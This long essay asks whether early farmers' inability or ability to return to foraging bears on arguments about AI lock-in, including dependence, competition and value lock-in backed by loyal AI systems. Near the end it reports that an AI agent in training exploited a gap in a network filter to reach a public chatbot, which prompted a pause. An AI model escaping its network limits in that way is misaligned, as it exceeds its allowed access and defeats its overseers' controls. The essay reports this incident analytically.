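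Suppose a valley has *N* hundred workers, who either all forage or all farm. Foraging brings each of them 10 − *N* units of food a day, and farming always brings 4. With 200 workers, foraging brings 8 units each, so nobody farms. Foraging brings less as the population grows, and at 600 workers it brings 4 units, the same as farming. Above 600, people farm, and if the population falls below 600 again, they go back to foraging. People leave farming at the same population at which they took it up, so there is no hysteresis yet.

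Now suppose the farmers clear the woods and drive away the game, so that foraging in the valley brings only 5 − *N*. This is more than the 4 that farming brings only if *N* is less than 1. People who took up farming when they reached 600 workers will not return to foraging until fewer than 100 are left.

| Workers | Food from farming | Food from foraging before clearing | Food from foraging after clearing |
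|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 600 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 400 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 200 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 50 | 4 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

If the valley grows to 800 workers and then loses three quarters of them, a loss as large as Stevens and Fuller estimate for mainland Britain, 200 remain. They can double their food by foraging if the woods are still there. If the woods have gone, they do better to keep farming, even though 200 people in the same valley had once lived well without crops.

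The woods may grow back, however. Suppose their recovery raises the return from foraging by one unit each generation. With 200 workers, foraging would equal farming after one generation and beat it after two. Clearing the land would then delay a return to foraging but not prevent it. But the farmers would have to let the woods recover, and people who still depend on their fields for food have good reason to keep them clear. Lenton and Scheffer add that grazing animals eat young trees and that cleared land burns more often in many climates, both of which keep forest from returning. Herders could therefore keep a landscape open with very little extra work.

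Farming can also improve foraging. In parts of Amazonia, old plots grow back into forest with more useful species than before. If farming had raised the return from foraging in the valley to 11 − *N*, people could have gone back to foraging once the number of workers fell to 700, which is more than there were when they left it. The difficulty of returning depended partly on how farmers had changed the land, and cereal fields and pasture probably damaged wild food more than forest gardens did.

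### What else held farmers in place?

Many of the societies that gave up farming had small populations or plenty of land, so population size was probably the main obstacle to going back. Crowding may also have led to more crowding. Weisdorf describes a model by the economist Luis Locay in which families have less reason to move around when each has less land. They settle down, which makes children easier to raise, and if this effect is strong enough, they have more children even as land runs short. Nobody has shown that prehistoric families behaved like this.

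Loss of foraging skills was probably a weaker obstacle. Foragers need to know where to find hundreds of plants and animals in each season, and which foods are poisonous until soaked or cooked. A village that lived on wheat for ten generations would forget much of this. But farmers in mixed economies kept using the knowledge, and some other farmers had foraging neighbours to learn from. The ancestors of the Moriori learned to live without their crops on the Chatham Islands. A people could therefore recover the skills over a few generations, though perhaps not during a famine, when they would need them most.

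A family that left in spring lost the crop in the field, and one that left in autumn had to carry its grain or abandon it. These losses could make any particular month a bad time to go, but they could not hold people for centuries, because a family ate its store within a year or two and houses needed rebuilding anyway. Scheidel points to a more lasting effect of stores and buildings. Farmers with fixed houses, heavy equipment, seed grain and stocks of food were exposed to organised attack, and must have had to respond. If they did so by living close together behind a wall, a family that went off to forage would have given up the wall's protection.

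*The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* (Freeman 2016) suggests another reason why large groups might have found it hard to return to foraging. When many foragers live together, they quarrel over food that grows or roams across shared land. A farmer gets more food from less land and has more control over it. Freeman proposes that people sometimes took up farming so that they could live in larger groups and share defence and information without so much conflict. If he is right, people who returned to foraging would have had to put up with more quarrels or split into smaller, more vulnerable groups.

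Freeman tested part of this idea on 61 small-scale farming societies that ethnographers had described. He modelled a society's territory, *A*, as

*A* = *C* *P*^(−*a*) *e*^(*bF*) *N*^*c*

where *N* is its population, *F* is the share of its food that comes from the wild, *P* measures how much sunlight and water plants receive, and *C*, *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Because *F* is in the exponent, each additional percentage point of wild food multiplies the land a society needs by the same factor. In the data, societies with more people and those that ate more wild food did have larger territories, while *P* made little difference. The sizes of the territories are ethnographers' estimates, and a pattern across 61 societies does not show why any of them began to farm. But it does suggest that even a partial return to wild food takes more land.

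The extra land might belong to somebody else. A village surrounded by other farms could not expand its hunting grounds as one in an empty valley could. Its neighbours might also become a threat. Weisdorf summarises an argument by the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas that groups which kept their numbers within the limits of local resources lost out to groups which encouraged growth, because a larger group could more easily keep others off its land. This is close to Diamond's argument about competition. Larger groups did not always win, since foragers outlasted the farmers on Gotland and may have displaced some in Utah. But larger groups had the advantage where harvests were reliable, and most farmers lived in such places.

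The Cheyenne traded for maize after they stopped growing it, so having farmers as neighbours was not always an obstacle to giving up farming. They still depended on other people continuing to farm. A few communities can live by exchanging meat for grain, but a whole region can do so only if there is surplus grain outside it.

### Rulers and the way out

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, emphasises people's lack of ways to leave. He calls a society a Goliath if one group dominates the rest by threatening violence. Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame* that Kemp traces such societies to three conditions: resources that others can easily see, steal and store; weapons that a few people can monopolise; and "caged land", which is hard to escape. Grain is a good example of the first. Kilian writes in *The Cost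 of Greatness* (2025) that Kemp's examples of people caged by geography are the Egyptians and Mesopotamians, who lived along rivers surrounded by desert.

Kemp asks why people could not escape from rulers, but a cage of this kind also made farming hard to give up. Anyone who left the Nile valley to avoid a tax collector also lost the food supply. The land outside the valley had not always been so poor. Graeber and Wengrow describe herders there between 5000 and 4000 BC for whom cereals were a minor pursuit, and Scheidel asks how far the drying of the Sahara pushed people in the valley towards serious farming. If the surrounding grassland shrank, a family would have lost its alternatives to farming without deciding anything about crops.

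Rulers also had reason to keep farmers in place, because stored grain is easier to tax than wild roots that a family digs up as needed. Wismayer reports Kemp's view that the Han dynasty intended the Great Wall to keep its own subjects in as well as raiders out. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimate that farming regions under states had three times the population density of those without states. Such density would have made a return to foraging even less practical.

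But states cannot explain why people kept farming before states existed. Kemp puts the gap between the beginning of agriculture and the rise of states at about 3,000 years. And if rulers were the main reason people kept farming, many should have stopped when their states fell. In Kemp's data, the average state lasted 326 years, and the largest empires only 155. Kilian reports Kemp's finding that people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. They were still farmers. A state's collapse might free people from its taxes, but the population usually remained too large to live on wild food. Limited exit options therefore help explain how rulers held on to farmers and, in places like Egypt, why farmers stayed in their fields, but they explain less about why farming continued after the rulers were gone.

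### How farming lasted when farmers gave it up

The same figures that Graeber and Wengrow give to their sceptic show how farming could be reversible in one region and permanent in the world. An increase from 5 million people to 900 million is enormous, but it took about 11,500 years. The average growth rate, *r*, is

*r* = ln(900/5) / 11,500 ≈ 0.00045

or about 0.045 per cent a year. A village of 100 people growing at this rate would gain one person every 22 years, and the world's population would double about every 1,500 years. Weisdorf cites estimates by the economist Michael Kremer that imply much the same rate between the beginning of farming and the Roman Empire, more than 80 times the average for the previous 300,000 years. The figures for early foragers are little more than informed guesses, so the ratio is very approximate.

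Growth this slow is compatible with many local disasters and reversals. Suppose that a region with 1 per cent of the world's people loses three quarters of them, and that the survivors all give up farming. The world's population falls by 0.75 per cent. If the population elsewhere grows at the average rate, the world total recovers in about 17 years. If the region declines over several centuries, as Britain did, the world total never falls.

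Farming could have disappeared only if every region had been without it at the same time, because otherwise farmers from one region could have moved back into another. If 20 farming regions each had a one in ten chance of being without farming in any given century, and the regions were independent, the chance that all 20 would be without it in the same century would be one in 100 billion billion. Real regions are not independent, because drought, cold and disease can affect several at once. Bevan and colleagues, for example, found that the population fell in all four of the areas they studied in Britain and Ireland. But no known shock was severe and widespread enough to end farming in Europe, China, Mexico and New Guinea at once.

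Population growth made a worldwide return to foraging less and less practical. On Harari's figures, a return in the first century AD would have required the population to fall by about 97 per cent. By 1800 the required fall was more than 99 per cent. Even if wild food could have supported 50 million people, ten times the number at the start of the Holocene, about 94 per cent of the population of 1800 would have had nothing to eat. Farming did not become permanent for everyone at once, because a small community with enough land could still give it up long after humanity as a whole could not. The Crow gave up maize in the eighteenth century, when hundreds of millions of people already had no such choice.

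## What do arguments about AI lock-in claim?

People who warn that advanced AI could lead to lock-in have at least three different processes in mind:

- Dependence: people come to need AI and lose the ability to do without it.
- Competition: nobody can afford to stop using AI while their rivals carry on.
- Value lock-in: AI keeps one set of goals in force, whether on behalf of a government, a company or the AI systems themselves.

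Lock-in through dependence or competition resembles the farming trap fairly closely, but value lock-in does not. The main argument for value lock-in starts with how easily past institutions collapsed.

### Dependence on systems that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. In its account, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or going on strike, but more because these systems cannot run without people. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and one that relies on human soldiers cannot treat the soldiers' families too badly. Firms pay wages because they need workers, who then spend the money on things they want.

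In simplified form, the process they fear runs like this:

1. Firms and governments give work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse lose out to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink, and so do the taxes people pay on them. Companies and states then have less reason to care what people want.
3. People seek protection in ways that weaken them elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
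4. In the end people cannot command resources or influence what happens, and may struggle to stay alive.

The closest precedent in these arguments is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tends to answer less to its citizens. Such states still need human police officers and officials, so they show only the beginning of how citizens could lose leverage over the state. Norway found oil and stayed democratic, which suggests that strong institutions can survive at least some of that loss.

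In one part of the argument, Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in abilities that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does. A society that later wanted to do without AI might then lack people with the skills to do so. This would closely resemble the loss of foraging skills.

But the dependence that most worries Kulveit and colleagues has no counterpart in early farming. Farmers needed their fields, but the fields also had to be worked, and a king who starved his peasants lost his harvest. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people who rely on systems that no longer rely on them, so they cannot bargain to reverse the change. Early farming may show that people can become unable to give something up, but it cannot show what happens when they also become unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues stress that no earlier technology has made people unnecessary.

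Their conclusion also depends on AI continuing to take over new kinds of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI took over half of all jobs and then stopped improving, employers and governments would still need people for the other half, and people would keep some of their influence.

### Competition that nobody can leave

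Competition can make a technology hard to give up even for people who don't depend on it. A country might still have all the officers and skills it needs to run an army without AI, but not dare to do so while its neighbour uses AI. To tell dependence from competition, we can imagine everyone giving up AI at once. They would all suffer if they depended on it, but might all be better off if only competition had kept them using it. An enforceable treaty could therefore end lock-in by competition, but it would not bring back lost skills.

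Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. Historians who doubt that technology drives history often say that it merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Kulveit and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

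This generalises Diamond's argument about farmers and foragers. Its premise is that groups that refuse a useful technology usually lose to groups that accept it. That premise still allows refusal, so the argument is consistent with communities having given up farming where they had no powerful neighbours.

Lock-in by competition also makes early choices less important. If rivalry always favours the most effective technology, societies should end up in much the same place from many starting points. Dafoe suspects that people often overstate path dependence, in which an early accident settles which technology wins. Defenders of the value lock-in argument think nearly the opposite, that whoever holds power at the right moment could settle what happens for millions of years.

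### The argument for value lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed version of the argument. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI. The paper assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that people could then build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It does not argue that anyone is likely to do so.

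The institution must first preserve information about its goals. Written laws lose their meaning over time, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma they never imagined. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer such questions, and so could a digital copy of a founder's brain, if this becomes possible.

Keeping several digital copies can protect such a mind from decay, because random errors are unlikely to strike most of the copies in the same place. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point, the chance that at least two out of three copies are wrong there is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about one in 100 million. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to keep copies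 in many places.

The institution must then carry out its goals faithfully. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AI could do every job the institution needs. For AI to do those jobs faithfully, people must solve the alignment problem, the still unsolved problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve it with enough time and effort. They expect misaligned systems to end up in charge if people fail to solve it and keep building more powerful AI anyway.

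Even a well-aligned system might change its goals as it learned. To prevent this, the institution could start an unaltered copy of the original system for each hard decision and give that copy only the information it needed. It could regularly reset the systems that do routine work, or let many copies with different experiences vote. A very cautious institution could ban any reasoning that might change its values, including most philosophy, and halt technological progress.

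Finally, the institution must prevent disruption from outside. Finnveden and colleagues assume it already has uncontested military and economic power. Few natural disasters could destroy copies all over the world, and an AI civilisation could survive years without sunlight if it had other energy sources. Loyal AI systems could outnumber everyone else and watch for attempts to build weapons or a rival power. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and, eventually, running out of usable resources.

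The argument depends heavily on the assumption of uncontested power. Keeping rivals down is much easier than overcoming them in the first place, and the paper's main claim covers only the case where most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution.

### What counts as lock-in, and how sure are they?

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a realistic chance afterwards. Human extinction would count. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before, and none is likely to adopt values from outside it. Values could still change within that set. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson takes the philosopher William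 MacAskill to use the term more strictly, for a future time when the values that control actions stop changing.

The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. A ruler, for example, might have the power to rewrite the constitution but never want to. Their idea of lock-in is therefore broader than the trap narrative. It includes a world government that could change its values but never will, whereas a farmer who prefers wheat but could go back to foraging is not trapped.

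They call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain that AI systems would carry out their goals faithfully. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but cannot identify and rule out every way that goals might drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and regard a probability of at least 20 per cent as fairly robust.

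### Why did earlier institutions not last?

No state has lasted close to a million years, which seems like strong evidence against lock-in on that timescale. In response, Finnveden and colleagues list what brought past governments down and ask whether each cause would still operate with advanced AI.

| Source of instability | Example | How it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
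| Ageing and death | Communist leaders in the Soviet Union and China died, and their successors changed course | AI systems do not age, and medicine may stop people ageing |
| New technology and ways of organising society | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could withstand such changes, and inventors may one day run out of major discoveries |
| Rebellion | Soldiers and police launched coups or let them happen | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and police |

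The evidence on ageing shows that removing one cause of political change would not be enough to make a regime last. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators who escaped old age would soon lose power for some other reason, so a lasting regime would have to deal with every serious threat at once.

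Finnveden and colleagues use farming as an example of how a new technology can upset an established order, not of how one can trap people. They write that agriculture brought larger groups of people together, and probably moved their values away from equality and towards hierarchy. Graeber and Wengrow would dispute this, but the argument depends little on it.

The argument for value lock-in therefore doesn't depend on any earlier transition having been irreversible. If farmers in Utah went back to wild food, their return would be one more example of the instability that Finnveden and colleagues expect to find in the past. Their argument does depend on AI being able to remove the causes of that instability, and they don't claim that their list of causes is complete. If societies also change because people argue, get bored or want to be unlike their neighbours, as Graeber and Wengrow suggest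 with their idea of schismogenesis, a regime would have to suppress or satisfy those impulses too.

### Holding power long enough to keep it

MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), though he finds "lock-in" an awkward term. He looks for events that could easily have gone another way, whose effects last roughly as long as those of human extinction would, and that predictably make the future better or worse.

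MacAskill accepts that civilisation has always been in flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and still settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change. It can't show that history has stable states to settle into, so his case depends on the particular technologies that might create them.

Several of these go beyond *AGI and Lock-in*. Rulers could design new people or AI systems to approve of them, and would then not need to watch for rebels. Individuals could alter their own minds so that they never doubted their religion or party. Lock-in would not necessarily require a world government, since two countries could each build armies of AI systems that enforced a treaty between them, provided that each could inspect the other's systems. If distant star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever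 settled them first might keep them indefinitely.

The process can begin before any of this technology exists. MacAskill describes a government that can probably hold on to power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how quickly the risks fall. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, and that the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the last. The government then has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and it will almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Because the periods double in length, the risk per year then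 has to fall by three quarters from one period to the next. Past rulers have often strengthened their hold on power, but none has kept doing so at anything like that rate for long. MacAskill claims that AI would make this possible.

He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is his own judgement, not the output of a model. Although he takes lock-in very seriously, he expects about two thirds of the variance to remain at the end of the century.

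### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his argument and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

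His list of what has kept societies changing overlaps with the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, but he adds the limits on how much any government can monitor, natural events such as changes in climate, and the wish of most modern governments to improve things. He thinks technology could greatly weaken all of these forces except competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad, and advanced technology would not obviously change that.

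Karnofsky gives three reasons why such competition might end anyway:

- The first country to develop very advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, and with it power over everyone else.
- The major powers might agree to divide up space and leave each other alone.
- Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

Even if competition continued, the future might be fairly predictable. Hanson had raised this objection to Karnofsky's case, expecting competition to fill the world with beings that spend nearly their whole lives working. Karnofsky therefore distinguishes three futures, one in which governments lock in whatever they like, one that competition shapes in predictable ways, and one that stays open.

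Lock-in by competition thus makes value lock-in harder. As long as rivals force a government to adopt whatever works best, it cannot hold on to values that put it at a disadvantage. To keep its values for a million years, it must defeat its rivals, reach an agreement with them or be able to ignore them. The two kinds of lock-in could still happen in sequence, with competition driving everyone to build powerful AI until one side wins and ends the competition.

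Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time. A society that wants to stay open must keep choosing to do so, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could bring it about. If the chance of lock-in were one in 1,000 per century, the chance of it happening at some point in a million years would be more than 99.99 per cent. That calculation assumes that the chance per century never falls and that nobody ever escapes lock-in, which is the point in dispute. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in this reasoning, and that most of his wider case would hold without it.

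### Who compares AI with the farming trap?

Few writers on AI lock-in discuss early farming in any detail, and those who do mostly borrow Diamond's argument about competition. The best known is the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) lists farming with arms races and cancer among fourteen examples of people following their incentives into a result that nobody wants. He writes that, whether or not farming was a mistake, each tribe had to take it up or die.

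Alexander infers from all his examples that intense competition makes people sacrifice anything that doesn't help them compete, and that new technology gives them more opportunities to do so. He expects that once robots can do every job better than people, companies will have no use for people as workers or customers. Farming is only an illustration, and his argument would lose little without it. To escape lock-in by competition, he proposes a superintelligent "Gardener" that holds human values and permanently suppresses competition, which would itself be value lock-in.

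Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, relies more on farming. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is Diamond's account of farming. He concludes only that something similar could happen again, for instance if digital minds compete and the ones that copy themselves fastest take over, and that this is worth worrying about. He acknowledges that the example may be wrong and farming may have improved people's lives, in which case an unchosen process would have had a good result.

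Dafoe mentions farming even more briefly in his interview. He says it probably made the typical person's health and welfare worse until the Industrial Revolution, and takes this as a sign that history is not simply the sum of what people try to achieve. Dafoe, Alexander and Assadi do not base their arguments on whether a farming village could have gone back to foraging.

Harari's version of the trap does depend on that, and Orange Pill Wiki's *The Agricultural Trap (Cognitive Form)*, a page with no named author, applies it to AI. According to the page, farmers could not return to foraging because their population had grown, and workers cannot give up AI because employers come to expect the output it makes possible. The comparison is weak at its most important point, because a population that has outgrown its wild food will starve without its crops, while employers can lower their expectations,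 particularly if their competitors do the same. Harari's modern parallel in *Sapiens* is email, which saved people time until everyone began to expect quick replies. People could escape that trap too, by agreeing to answer more slowly.

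## Does the history of early farming count against AI lock-in?

Writers on AI lock-in generally expect it to come through dependence, competition or fixed values, and prehistoric farmers who changed course do not refute any of these views. The farming record does count against the claim that a society is locked in as soon as it adopts a technology, since some people gave up maize or wheat, but few of these writers make that claim.

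We can learn more from the conditions the reversals had in common. People who gave up farming generally had another source of food and still knew how to get it. Their communities could split up, and seldom had powerful farming neighbours competing for the same land. They also had a long time before their population grew too large to live on wild food. We can ask whether each of these conditions holds for AI.

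### A working alternative

The Crow could hunt bison instead of farming, and people around the Great Salt Lake could turn to fish and waterfowl. The alternative to AI is usually people doing the work themselves, and that option has deteriorated less than wild food supplies had after centuries of farming. In 2020 people did nearly all the work that AI does now. AI also has not caused population growth, which is what trapped the villagers in Harari's account.

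However, output can grow beyond what people could sustain without AI, much as farming populations grew beyond what foraging could support. Suppose a company uses AI to build ten times as much software as its engineers could maintain themselves. The engineers still have all their skills, but there are too few of them to maintain it all without AI.

Security is harder still, because the protection people need depends on what their attackers use. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If so, a bank could not return to purely human security while criminals used AI, however good its staff were. As in the valley where farmers had cleared the woods, the spread of the technology would itself have ruined the old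 way of living without it.

### Retained skills

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The optimistic interpretation is that engineers who steer the work resemble farmers who kept hunting, because they still know what the software has to do and can tell when AI gets it wrong.

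But steering is a different skill from writing code. An engineer may remain a good reviewer while getting slower at writing, and a new recruit may never learn to write well. The share of code that AI writes, like the share of maize in a diet, shows how much people use something but not whether they could manage without it. To find out, a company would have to stop using AI for a while and see how its engineers coped.

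There is some evidence of what AI companies would lose. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its own successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the effect has grown quickly since then.

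The evaluator METR studied the same question at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

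If the estimate is right, Anthropic would progress at roughly half its present speed without AI. That would be a heavy commercial loss, but the company could still do its work, whereas a village that lost half its food would starve.

Harari also thought that farmers stayed because nobody remembered living differently. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so nearly every adult remembers working without such tools. That makes it easier to go back, but only until today's workers retire, unless schools keep teaching people to do the work unaided.

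### Separate communities

Farming could shrink in one place and grow in another because communities decided separately. Scottish islanders planted more barley while people on the mainland planted less, and the Crow left the Missouri while the Hidatsa stayed. Separate decisions are also possible with AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. Hospitals, firms and countries can also make their own rules.

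These communities are much less separate than Neolithic villages, though. A pupil in Los Angeles can use a chatbot at home, and will later compete for jobs with people from districts that allowed chatbots. A handful of companies also supply the strongest models, so one company's decision can affect millions of users on the same day, while no single decision could have changed what all early farmers grew.

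Having many communities also helped make farming permanent for humanity, and nobody could have negotiated an end to it everywhere. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, so a few governments could in principle agree to stop its development. This concentration makes it harder for one school or firm to choose differently from the rest, but easier for the whole world to change course. It also makes value lock-in easier, since anyone who wanted to impose one set of goals would have fewer rivals to defeat or persuade.

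### Weak competition

Competitors in AI have said in public that they would like to slow down together. In September 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui adds that agreement could be difficult. Days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that work on its risks can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

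This is encouraging because an enforceable agreement can end lock-in by competition. There is no sign that early farmers knew they were in such a contest, let alone discussed how to end it. Amodei also thinks competition can encourage caution. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and a company can copy a practice that helps attract staff much more easily than one that gives up a lead.

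The companies' actions are less encouraging. Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a new frontier model could not be used to improve its successors. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. The Straits Times describes the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

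OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, shows the same strain. According to Fortune (2026), it commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the critical level of risk until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that a 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

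Karpf agrees that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous, and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down. A slowdown could help the leader stay ahead, so rivals have some reason to distrust the proposal even if it is sincere.

Rivalry between countries is harder to settle. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes nearly the opposite view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years,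 far longer than the American lead. If the negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Both men therefore accept that a country cannot safely stop alone for long. Of the five conditions, weak competition is the one AI most clearly fails to meet. The Crow could give up maize without losing their land to the Hidatsa, but a laboratory that gave up AI would expect to lose its customers, its staff and perhaps its influence over what its rivals did.

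### Time

Cereals in southwest Asia took about 3,000 years, or some 120 generations, to go from first cultivation to full domestication. AI is changing much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold a year and would double about 83 times in one 25-year human generation, though no one should expect the trend to last anywhere near that long.

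The first figure measures how long a plant took to evolve, and the second measures how quickly a machine's abilities grow. Neither measures how fast people come to depend on the result. A better comparison from farming is Belize, where maize went from undetectable in people's bones to a staple in about 700 years, or 28 generations. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for dependence on AI. A crop or a machine can also improve before people come to depend on it, as squash and maize did in Mexico.

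There are also reasons to doubt the second figure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, though the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

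A larger objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 41 would amount to a delay of only about 19 months if performance improved as fast on real work as on tests, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

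Even so, the contrast with farming holds. If the doubling time for real work were as long as two years, AI abilities would still double about twelve times within one generation.

The effect of AI's speed on lock-in is less obvious. A fast change is easier to notice. No villager could compare her life with that of an ancestor 50 generations earlier, but people today can see AI's effects on their own work within a few years and respond while they still have their old skills. But laws, treaties and school curricula also take years to change. On METR's trend, the length of task AI can complete grows almost sevenfold in ten months, so a rule that made sense in September may cover very different systems by the following June.

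### Is a pause the same as giving something up?

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, as it reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, an AI agent working on a search task during training had failed to reach a search engine, then exploited a gap in the network filter to reach a public chatbot. An automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company did not rule out more.

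KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the pause covered internal use of the company's most advanced systems, which OpenAI has since resumed along with training, now without internet access. The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service that OpenAI sells to other businesses. OpenAI showed that it could work for 11 days without its best models, which is some evidence against complete dependence, but its staff still had older models to use.

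Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. For scale, METR's doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

| Measure | What stops | Length | Share of doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | 10% |
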